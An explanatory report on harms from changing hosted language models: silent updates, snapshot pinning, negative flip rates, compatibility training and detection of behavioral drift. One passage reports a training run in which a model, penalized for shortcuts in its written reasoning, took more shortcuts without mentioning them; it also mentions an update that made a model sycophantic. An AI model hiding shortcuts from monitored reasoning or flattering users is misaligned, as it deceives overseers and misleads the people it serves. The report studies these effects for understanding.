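# Harms from changing deployed model behavior that users have come to depend on

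## How a deployed model changes and what users come to rely on

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people and businesses use models that run on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They reach these models through a chat app or through an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. After release, providers continue to fix faults, adjust tone, cut costs and withdraw old models. Some changes are value corrections, meaning deliberate changes to what a model treats as right, wrong or appropriate, but many only make it faster or better at some task. Any of these changes can remove behavior that people's software or working habits depend on, or that people have become attached to.

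In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeper writes a program that sends scanned invoices to a hosted model and asks for the total. The model always puts the number in the same sentence: "Happy to help, the total you asked for is 412.50, and I hope that's useful!" The program extracts the text between "asked for is" and the next comma. The provider regards the extra words as a fault and removes them. The model now answers "412.50", which is correct, but the program can't find the phrase it searches for and files the invoice with a total of zero.

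### The layers a provider can change

A change in any of several layers could have removed the bookkeeper's sentence. The lowest layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how probable each possible next word is. A system prompt, a block of standing instructions, goes before every conversation. Safety filters screen requests and answers and can block them. A router selects which model answers a message, sometimes overriding the user's choice. Sampling settings control how the service picks each word from the model's probabilities; at a low "temperature", for example, it picks the most likely word almost every time. Serving software runs the computation on the provider's machines. The last layer is the list of models the provider offers.

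Changes outside the weights can matter a good deal. An instruction to be brief, for example, would remove a padded sentence as surely as retraining would. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped most final answers at 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss, but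 a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. The three changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the plain API.

The serving layer changes too, usually for the better. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 without changing its weights, and in March it fixed the component that reads images for GPT-5.4 without changing the model's name. But InfoQ (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) states that one of these bugs, which sent requests to the wrong place, affected up to 16% of requests. Routing can also surprise users when it works as designed. Reddit users quoted by InfoQ (2026) complained that Claude Code hands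 subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expect, and that they can see this only in detailed logs. One of them pointed out that a person working interactively notices a drop in quality at once, while an automated pipeline may carry it through several more tasks.

People outside the provider often cannot tell which layer changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study that put the same questions to several chatbots every day. On September 27, 2026, Mistral, a French provider, moved the researchers' account to a new chat interface. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, and its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Mistral does not state which model the new interface uses, and the change might be in the weights, the prompt or something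 else. A change over time in how a hosted model answers the same requests is called behavioral drift, whatever its cause.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirements

Developers can partly protect themselves from model changes by requesting a snapshot, which is a fixed, usually dated version of a model, instead of an alias, which is a general name that the provider can point to different versions over time. In Anthropic's catalog, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest snapshot of that version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. OpenAI's chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI announced new versions under that name in late May, late June and early August of 2026.

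In 2025 Anthropic's *Models overview* advised customers to use specific versions in production, since its aliases typically switched to a new version within a week of its release. If the bookkeeper had done so, her program would probably have kept working. Pinning a version does not prevent every change, however. Anthropic promises that the weights and configuration behind a model name will not change, but it reserves the right to change the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, and acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. Some models also have no snapshot to pin. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer wrote that after much trial and error, only gpt-5-chat-latest had given the desired output, and that there was no way to pin it.

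An update changes the model behind a name that still works, and a silent update does so without notice from the provider. A retirement is when a model stops answering requests, and a deprecation is the announcement that this will happen. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses "shutdown" for retirement and lists July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date of gpt-5-chat-latest, the model that the forum developer had wanted to pin. Pinning a snapshot postpones a change but cannot prevent it, because snapshots are also retired. OpenAI deprecated the first GPT-5 snapshot, dated August 7, 2025, in June 2026 and will shut it down on December 11, after six months' notice, the minimum it gives for such models.

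A retirement stops the bookkeeper's program with an error message, so she knows she has to migrate (move the program to another model). After an update, the program keeps running but fills her ledger with zeros.

### Where the superfluous sentence came from

A model can pick up a habit, such as saying "Happy to help", without anyone at the provider choosing it. A model first learns from a huge body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, has people or other models score its attempts, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Any trait that regularly appears in high-scoring answers also becomes more probable. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents one such case in unusual detail. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more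 and more often. Its researchers traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that reward favored answers containing the creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy style accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but mentions also rose in training samples that did not use it, and some of the model's own answers mentioning the creatures went into later training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added a line to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions. Users who wanted them back could delete that line.

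Providers document some of the behavior they intend. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call the spec a living document, and its August 18, 2026 revision clarified, among other things, how assistants should treat false premises. Such general principles don't describe most of a model's actual habits, including how it words the text around a number.

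### Hyrum's law

Software engineers faced the bookkeeper's problem long before language models. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who had spent years improving widely shared code, noticed that even the simplest change to a library caused failures in some distant system. His colleague Titus Winters named the observation Hyrum's law: once an API has enough users, the promises in its contract do not matter, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody" (quoted in Willison, 2018). This dependence builds up unnoticed. If a service has always been fast, some customer's product will come to need that speed, even if speed was never guaranteed. With enough customers, the real interface becomes everything the system does, including its faults. Engineers call it "bug-for-bug compatibility" when they preserve a fault because too much depends on it.

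The contract for ordinary software at least defines the limits of what is promised, but a hosted language model has hardly any contract about behavior. As Chishti and colleagues point out, the provider defines no behavioral specification that customers could test against. A copy of OpenAI's API reference on the site of Apidog, a maker of API tools, even lists changes in how a prompt works between snapshots among the "backwards-compatible (non-breaking) changes". By that definition, the bookkeeper's program never broke, because the interface still accepts her request and returns text.

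Users also don't state much of what they want. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, advising travelers and describing products), wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, and checked whether the answers met them. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. For format requirements the share was 70.7%, probably because post-training teaches models common formats. Developers therefore often get behavior they want without asking for it, and nothing prompts them to write those requirements down.

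Behavior that users get without asking for it is less stable across model versions than behavior they request. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts between versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3, most results held steady or improved. But performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't specify that answers should be easy to skim, the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce such answers than the May snapshot.

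Stating every requirement in the prompt works for the bookkeeper, who could ask for the number alone or for a fixed format. It works less well in general, since accuracy fell by as much as 19% as Yang and colleagues added more requirements to a prompt. Developers can also only state the requirements they know they have, and models can fail to follow even those. In a small manual test of seven Claude models by Chishti and colleagues, some models added explanations to answers that were supposed to contain only code, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata.

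### Four kinds of dependence

Users depend on a model's behavior most literally through their prompts and output parsers, the code that picks an answer out of the surrounding text, as in the invoice program. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) warned that a sudden change in format could break a downstream pipeline, and measured how large such a change could be. They asked GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. The average response shrank from 638 characters in the March 2023 version to 4 in the June version, which left no reasoning for a program to read.

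A second group of customers fine-tunes a provider's model, which means training its weights further on their own examples. If the bookkeeper had fine-tuned a model on years of her invoices, her version would depend on the base model and would be lost when the provider removed the base model. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, among others. For each, it recommends a newer base model, which lacks the customer's training.

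People build working routines around what they have learned about a model. A clerk who uses one to read invoice totals may have found that it is reliable on printed invoices and shaky on handwritten ones, and so check only the handwritten ones. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how an update affects this kind of knowledge in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Paid online workers judged whether objects in a game were defective, with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so workers could earn more by learning where the adviser failed. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85% for some teams. These teams did worse than those that kept the old adviser if the new one made mistakes where the old one had been right, and better if it did not.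 Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user if the new system is right on every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. The game was artificial and the adviser was not a language model, but the clerk would have the same problem if a more accurate model began to misread printed invoices.

Routines around language models take work to build. *Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) followed workers for seven months and describes how they split their tasks into pieces the system could process and slowly adapted their practices to its limits. Habits form early. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzed about 140,000 chatbot sessions and found that users repeated phrasings from their first sessions 5 to 50 times as often as other phrasings. Users also started experimenting again after switching from GPT-3.5 to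 GPT-4, which suggests that people can relearn, though it takes some time. Losing the tools altogether is harder on them. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers who kept diaries during four days without language models likened it to losing an everyday technology.

The fourth kind of dependence is personal attachment. Some users would miss a familiar phrase like "Happy to help" for its own sake. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts on X protesting OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something close to it, and 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model's particular output. About 6% expressed both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all protesting, so the figures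 show that the two kinds of dependence exist and overlap, but not how common either is among users.

### What counts as harm

A change harms a user if it leaves them worse off than they would have been had the service stayed the same. The baseline is the old service, including its faults, rather than what the provider promised or what a sensible customer would have built. By this standard, an update that removes a padding sentence from a model's answers harms a bookkeeper if her parser relied on that sentence and her ledger is corrupted as a result, even if the new answers are better and her parser was fragile. This definition doesn't settle whether she or the provider should bear the loss. It does count gains from the same update, so if the update also taught the model to read handwriting, the hours she saves are weighed against the damage to her ledger.

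The old service was also doing harm, however. Customers who pay by the amount of text were paying for the padding in every answer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users at the expense of truth or their interests, is a far more serious fault. It can do damage every day it stays in place, often to people who like it and would never complain. A comparison that uses the unchanged service as its baseline leaves out all of this harm, so anyone deciding whether to make a correction has to count it separately.

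Harm is harder to assess when users are attached to a model, because a fault in the model may have helped create the attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to fight its withdrawal, which would make the attachment a safety concern. Even so, a user who grieves for such a model has lost something, and the loss counts as harm however the attachment arose.

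## Why fixing one behavior changes others

The bookkeeper's provider wanted to delete only one superfluous sentence, but training is rarely that precise. The same billions of weights help to produce every answer, so no single part of a model stores the sentence. An adjustment that makes the sentence less probable in one kind of answer also shifts the probabilities of words in others.

### How a correction spreads

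A toy model with three weights shows how training on one type of request can change behavior on another. Suppose the model adds a friendly sentence whenever a score is above zero, and the score is the sum of a general friendliness weight and a weight for the type of request. The general weight is 3, the weight for invoices is −1 and the weight for condolence letters is −2. Invoices score 2 and letters score 1, so both get a friendly sentence. The provider then trains the model on invoices alone until their score falls to −1. The general weight and the invoice weight contribute equally to that score, so training lowers each by 1.5. This reduces the general weight to 1.5 and the score for letters to −0.5. The model stops adding a friendly sentence to condolence letters, although the training data contained no letters.

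A provider can limit these side effects by including examples in the training data of behavior it wants to keep. If it had included some condolence letters, training would have lowered the invoice weight more and the general weight less. But the provider can only protect behavior it knows about, and by Hyrum's law users also depend on behavior that nobody at the provider has noticed.

The letters changed so easily because their score was only 1 above the threshold. Researchers call this distance the margin. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes how, in image classifiers that have to learn new categories, a slight shift can overturn even correct, confident answers when margins are small. It proposes preserving the margins of the old categories during training, which can leave the model worse at the new ones.

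Changes to the training signal spread even more widely. In post-training, the score for an answer often combines several aims. Suppose it adds the points for helpfulness to half the points for brevity. A long answer with 8 points for helpfulness and 1 for brevity scores 8.5, while a short answer with 6 and 4 scores 8. If the provider counts brevity in full to get rid of padding, the long answer scores 9 and the short one scores 10. The new weighting applies to every request in training, including those where the user needed the longer explanation.

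Changing a training signal can also hide a fault instead of removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, according to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

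Providers also rarely release one correction at a time. A new version may combine new data, changed rewards and a revised system prompt, and these can interact. Testing ten changes one at a time leaves all 45 possible pairs untested. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. Combining changes also makes faults harder to trace, as Anthropic found with the three overlapping changes to Claude Code.

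### Counting the answers that break

Even an update that only adds training data turns some right answers wrong. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, trained a small language model to sort requests to a voice assistant into 60 types. When they retrained it from scratch on 1,500 examples instead of 1,000, its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.4%, but 3.3% of the test cases went from right to wrong.

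Such a case is a negative flip: the old model handled it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases to which this happens:

negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) ÷ (all cases)

Researchers first used this measure for image classifiers and now apply it to new versions of language models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that they also apply it to preference alignment, the training that steers a model toward the answers people prefer.

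Suppose that an old model gets 80 of 100 cases right and its replacement gets 85 right:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 cases right. The new model gets 13 cases right that the old one got wrong, but it fails 8 that the old one got right, so its total is 80 − 8 + 13 = 85 and its negative flip rate is 8%. A release announcement that gives only the two averages shows a gain of 5 points. The averages would be the same if the update had no negative flips, or if it had 15 because all of the new model's errors fell on cases the old model got right. A customer whose work consists of the 8 flipped cases sees accuracy fall from 100% to zero.

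The number of negative flips also depends on who decides which answers are right. The bookkeeper's total was 412.50 both before and after the update, so a test that checks the number finds no flip, but a test that runs her parser finds one on every invoice. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual measure ignores changes between two right answers or between two wrong ones. It argues that even a change from one wrong answer to another can matter, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistakes. Value corrections can also require a new test. If the old test marks a flattering answer as right, every successful correction of flattery counts as a negative flip, and the provider has to rewrite the test before the rate is meaningful.

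### An early study of OpenAI's models

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) studied how updates affect developers who use a hosted model to detect toxic comments. They took five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each of the ten pairs as a possible update. They tested the models on 1,000 comments from the news-comment platform Civil Comments and 174 discussions from the code-sharing site GitHub. Their four prompts were a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed description of toxicity, and a short instruction with two worked examples.

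Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, and in most of those it fell by more than 5%. The models are long outdated, and few customers would have gone through all ten of these updates, so the figure is weak evidence of how often updates hurt today. The more useful finding is that in 55% of the updates, the same change helped some prompts and hurt others on the same task. When gpt-3.5-turbo moved from its March 2023 snapshot to its June one, accuracy on Civil Comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the worked examples. Developers who used the alias got this change automatically. Two customers with the same task could therefore have correctly reached opposite conclusions about whether the model had improved.

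Another update had opposite effects on accuracy in the two collections of text. Between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8% on Civil Comments and fell by 16.8% on the GitHub discussions. Ma and colleagues suspect that a new training method was responsible. The newer model may simply have become less likely to call text toxic, which would explain both results. Only 41 of the 1,000 Civil Comments were toxic, so a program that answered "non-toxic" every time would have scored 95.9%, more than any of the models achieved with any prompt. Accuracy there depends mostly on how rarely a model labels non-toxic comments as toxic. On GitHub, 74 of the 174 discussions were toxic, so missing toxic ones lowers accuracy much more.

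The distribution of the errors fits this explanation. Across all the updates, toxic discussions made up less than half of the GitHub data but 90% of the regressions on it. Discussions with severe or politically triggered toxicity were overrepresented among the regressions. Negative flips of this kind repeatedly affect the same customers. If the model's standard for toxicity did move, the update would have helped a moderator with mostly harmless comments and hurt one with many hostile threads.

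Overall, 10.9% of predictions regressed from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where an update raised accuracy, at least one previously correct prediction became wrong. Ma and colleagues estimated the models' confidence by running each text 20 times with sampling settings that allowed the answer to vary. In 63.8% of the regressions, the answer never varied. Developers therefore can't assume that an update will preserve correct answers in cases where a model seems confident.

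### Small gains can come with many flips

When a provider replaces a base model, customers who fine-tuned the old one have to repeat their training on the new one. Echterhoff and colleagues reproduced this situation with several families of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each task, they trained one adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the base model) for the old version and another for the new version, using the same data and procedure so that only the base model differed.

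Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, barely changed from Llama 1 (72.7%) to Llama 2 (72.9%), but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, accuracy more than doubled, from 32.4% to 69.8%, and only 2.5% of answers went from right to wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues generally found more of these flips when the gain in accuracy was small. A much better model mostly keeps the old model's right answers and adds to them, while a model of about equal accuracy may have fixed some mistakes and introduced others.

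A negative flip rate can also be low because the old model solved few problems in the first place. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the school math problems in GSM8K. Its successor had a negative flip rate of just 2.0%, but it failed more than half of the problems Phi 1 had solved.

The highest rates that Echterhoff and colleagues report, above 60%, also need to be read with care. In their detailed results, the rates are 2% to 12% for multiple choice and math, and 33% to 55% for dialogue summaries. For the summaries, they counted any drop in a score for word overlap with a reference summary as a flip. If two models write equally good summaries, each will score lower than the other about half the time, so a rate near 50% would be expected even if users noticed no difference.

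Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, repeated the exercise with newer open-weight models. They divide the number of flips by the cases the old model got right, and not by all cases, so their percentages are higher than the usual rate would be. By their method, the example with 8 flips would give 8 out of 80, or 10%. Their results for the move from Qwen2.5 (September 2024) to Qwen3 (April 2025), two versions of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were:

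| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old model's right answers | Of these, now wrong | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +4.5 | 147 | 61 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K (school math) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| MATH (competition math) | +7.5 | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 125 | 15 | 12.0% |
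| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 | 13.5% |

The new model was more accurate on all six tests, but on each it got some questions wrong that the old model had got right. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old model answered the blue whale and the new one answered the howler monkey. On the general-knowledge test, which had 3,000 questions, the usual negative flip rate (the share of all questions that went from right to wrong) was 12.2%.

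The large losses on the first two tests probably overstate the damage. Both tests are multiple-choice, and the models had to answer without first working through the question. On GPQA, their accuracy was close to that of random guessing, so some of the old model's right answers must have been lucky guesses that users couldn't have come to rely on. The programming results are more worrying because working code is hard to write by chance, and the updated model failed about one in eight of the problems the old model had solved. However, the programming test sets are small, with only 15 flips on HumanEval.

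All the models in this study have 7 to 9 billion weights, and Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning, so the figures don't carry over directly to the much larger models behind ChatGPT or Claude. They chose open-weight models to predict flips from the models' internal workings, which hosted services don't expose. Counting flips requires only the answers, so a customer with access to two hosted snapshots can do it. Customers will find few flips on tests that leading models now almost always pass, since a new model can't have more negative flips than errors. Flips can still occur on tasks where models fail, and in properties such as format and tone that these tests don't measure. For example, Yang and colleagues measured a drop in easy-to-skim answers between two GPT-4o snapshots.

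Flipped answers were predictable only in some cases. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence in the old model was a fairly good warning. Across five updates, an answer that flipped had lower confidence than one that didn't flip in 74% to 84% of comparisons. On HumanEval the figure was 44% to 64%, where chance would give 50%. Sheng and Lu also compared the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text. This helped more often with code and harder math, but no signal worked best everywhere.

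### Pulling the new model toward the old one

A provider can try to reduce negative flips during training. Echterhoff and colleagues propose training a "compatibility adapter", which starts as a copy of the new base model's adapter and then goes through the task's training data once more. For each token (a word or part of a word), the training procedure checks whether the adapted model predicts it correctly. If it does, training moves the adapted model's probabilities toward those of the new model, and if it doesn't, toward those of the old model, which may have predicted the token correctly. This produces a single model, so the customer doesn't have to keep the old one running.

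For the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut the negative flip rate on HellaSwag by about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, perhaps because the adapter combined what the two models knew. Fewer errors mean fewer flips, but errors fell by only about a quarter, so the accuracy gain doesn't explain the whole reduction. In the summarization tests, flips fell by 16% to 27%.

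The method helped little when the new model was far better than the old one. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, it cut flips on GSM8K by 2% and lowered accuracy by 3 points, because the old model had little worth preserving. Between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, flips on HellaSwag rose slightly.

Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their method might also carry biases from the old model into the new one, which they did not test. This is a serious drawback for a value correction, because wherever the new model has not yet learned the corrected behavior, the method would pull it toward the old model's faulty behavior. A provider could leave out examples of the fault and use the method only to protect unrelated skills. It would then need to know which examples involve the fault, and the toy model with the condolence letters shows why that is difficult.

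Weight interpolation, the method of Schumann and colleagues, is simpler. It takes a weighted average of each weight in the old model and the same weight in the new one:

combined weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

The number α lies between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.2 in the old model and is 0.6 in the new one, an α of 0.25 gives 0.5. A larger α keeps more of the old model's habits but loses more of the new one's improvements. The provider can choose α after training and change it later without retraining, for instance if users complain that too much has broken.

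Averaging the weights of the old and new models works only if the new model began as a copy of the old one. Models trained separately can reach similar accuracy with very different weights, and averaging those weights may produce a model that does worse than either. Schumann and colleagues found this when they averaged the old model with one that had not started from it.

Starting from the old model prevents many negative flips. In a test with customers' questions to a bank, an update trained afresh had 86.2% accuracy and a negative flip rate of 3.0%. Continuing from the old model gave about the same accuracy and a rate of 1.6%, and interpolation lowered the rate to 0.8%, with 85.5% accuracy. On the voice-assistant requests, interpolation lowered the rate from 3.3% to 1.4%. Averaging 16 separately trained new models before mixing in the old one lowered it further, to 0.7%, but took 16 times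 as much training.

These were small classifiers that chose from a fixed list of labels, and Schumann and colleagues left tests on text generation for later work. Interpolation worked less well in updates where the new model had to learn categories that the old one had never seen. Accuracy on those categories dropped rapidly to zero once the old weights dominated the average. In a test with a new category of news, interpolation lowered the negative flip rate only from 4.2% to 3.6%, about the same as the 3.5% of a model trained afresh. A corrected value resembles a new category because the old model lacks it. Mixing in the old weights would therefore probably weaken the correction along with the side effects, and a provider would have to measure both at each value of α.

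### Leaving the old model's answers alone

A provider can also keep the old model and use it for the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one programming test, this repaired 29.4% of the negative flips and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other tests, it repaired a similar share but produced no net gain, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The researchers chose the signals for identifying risky requests after seeing the results, so a provider that had to choose in advance would probably do worse. It would also have to pay to run two models. If the update was a value correction, the uncorrected model would still answer every request sent back to it.

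A provider can instead leave the model's weights untouched and put the correction in a separate component. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* does this for models that answer questions about images and should decline when a question has no answer. The added component can veto an answer but can't replace it with a different one. The method sets the veto threshold using images set aside for that purpose, to limit how many of the model's correct answers are lost. The component can therefore do damage only by causing unnecessary refusals, which are easier to notice and count than new wrong answers. But a veto can only correct faults where giving no answer is acceptable, so it could block dangerous instructions but couldn't turn flattery into honest criticism.

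## How changes in a hosted model are detected and measured

Counting negative flips requires answers from both the old model and the new one. After a silent update, customers can no longer query the old model and may not know that anything has changed. Researchers have developed statistical tests that can detect such changes using only requests that any customer could send. A 2023 study of ChatGPT's models partly motivated this work and set off a dispute about what the study had measured.

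### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on eight tasks. OpenAI still offered both snapshots, so the researchers could put the same questions to each. GPT-4's results were:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
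| Counting "happy numbers" (a digit puzzle) | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Multi-step questions, with a search tool | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Writing code | Runs as delivered and passes tests | 52% | 10% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | Exact matches | about 25% | 27.4% |

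GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, apparently because the June version worked through the steps before answering. The March version tended to answer "No" first and then work through steps that led to "Yes".

The drop in working code came from the formatting around the code. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, asked for code only, and submitted the replies unaltered to the site's automatic judge. The June version of GPT-4 put three backquote marks and the word "python" before its code and three more marks after it. A chat window displays text marked this way as a box of code, but in Python the marks are a syntax error. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, GPT-4's score, which had fallen 42 points in the original test, rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

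Formatting also affected the multi-step questions, on which GPT-4 seemed to do much better in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer but didn't write it in the format the search tool required, so the tool returned an error. Some of the June gain may therefore come from replies the tool could parse.

### Changed behavior or lost ability

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that it showed a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behavior is what it does with a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities in the long and expensive first phase of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so companies do it regularly, and it can bring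 out or suppress a capability.

Their main example was the test on prime numbers. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. On such a test, a program that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score and one that always answers "composite" gets zero, though neither does any mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. The model's default guess had changed, but neither version could reliably tell primes from composites.

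Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the figures of 84.0% and 51.1%. The June result supports the objection, since that version called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite and was right about half the time because about half of them were. The March result looks more like real ability, though easy questions may explain much of it. If that version recognized 97.6% of the primes, as before, it must have recognized about 70% of the composites. The researchers drew the composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model could therefore have reached nearly the same score by looking at the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30, which is probably why they saw so little ability. They also noticed that the March version would list the divisors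 to check and then declare the number prime without dividing by any of them.

The June version did get worse at following a request for step-by-step reasoning. The request raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made no difference to the June version, which did not follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this. The June version also got worse at following other instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the share of replies that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, because the June version used the brackets but capitalized the first letter.

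If a model starts answering "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]", that isn't evidence that its abilities have changed, but it can break a program that searches for "[yes]". Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that changes in behavior do this kind of damage. People find working prompts through long trial and error, and it doesn't help them much to know that the model could still do the task with a different prompt.

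### Labels that don't identify the system

Chen and colleagues knew they were comparing two versions, but a customer who suspects a silent update first has to establish that the model changed. The simplest solution would be for providers to label each answer with the exact system that produced it. OpenAI's older API returns such a label, the system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind the answer. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these labels over two months by sending an identical prompt to six model names. The steadiest of the six, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different labels, and the most common one came with only 18.8% of its answers. The gpt-4.1 alias returned 223 different labels. Labels that change this often are useless as a warning of an update. OpenAI has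 marked the fingerprint as deprecated, and its newer API leaves it out.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers and found none that lets an outsider check whether the system answering a request is the one described in the provider's safety evaluation. Eight publish release notes, but these cover new models and prices more reliably than changes in behavior, and only two providers flag changes that matter for safety. Such a check is technically feasible. Replicate, which hosts models from many developers, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents that changes if any part of them changes.

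### Detection as a hypothesis test

Without a reliable label, customers have to infer from the answers whether the system has changed. Statisticians would test the hypothesis that it is unchanged against the hypothesis that it has changed. "Unchanged" means that every possible answer to a prompt is as probable as before. The same prompt can still get different answers, because chance plays a part in most of them.

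A test for changes in a hosted model has to determine whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Chen and colleagues gave their opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, so chance alone can't account for the change.

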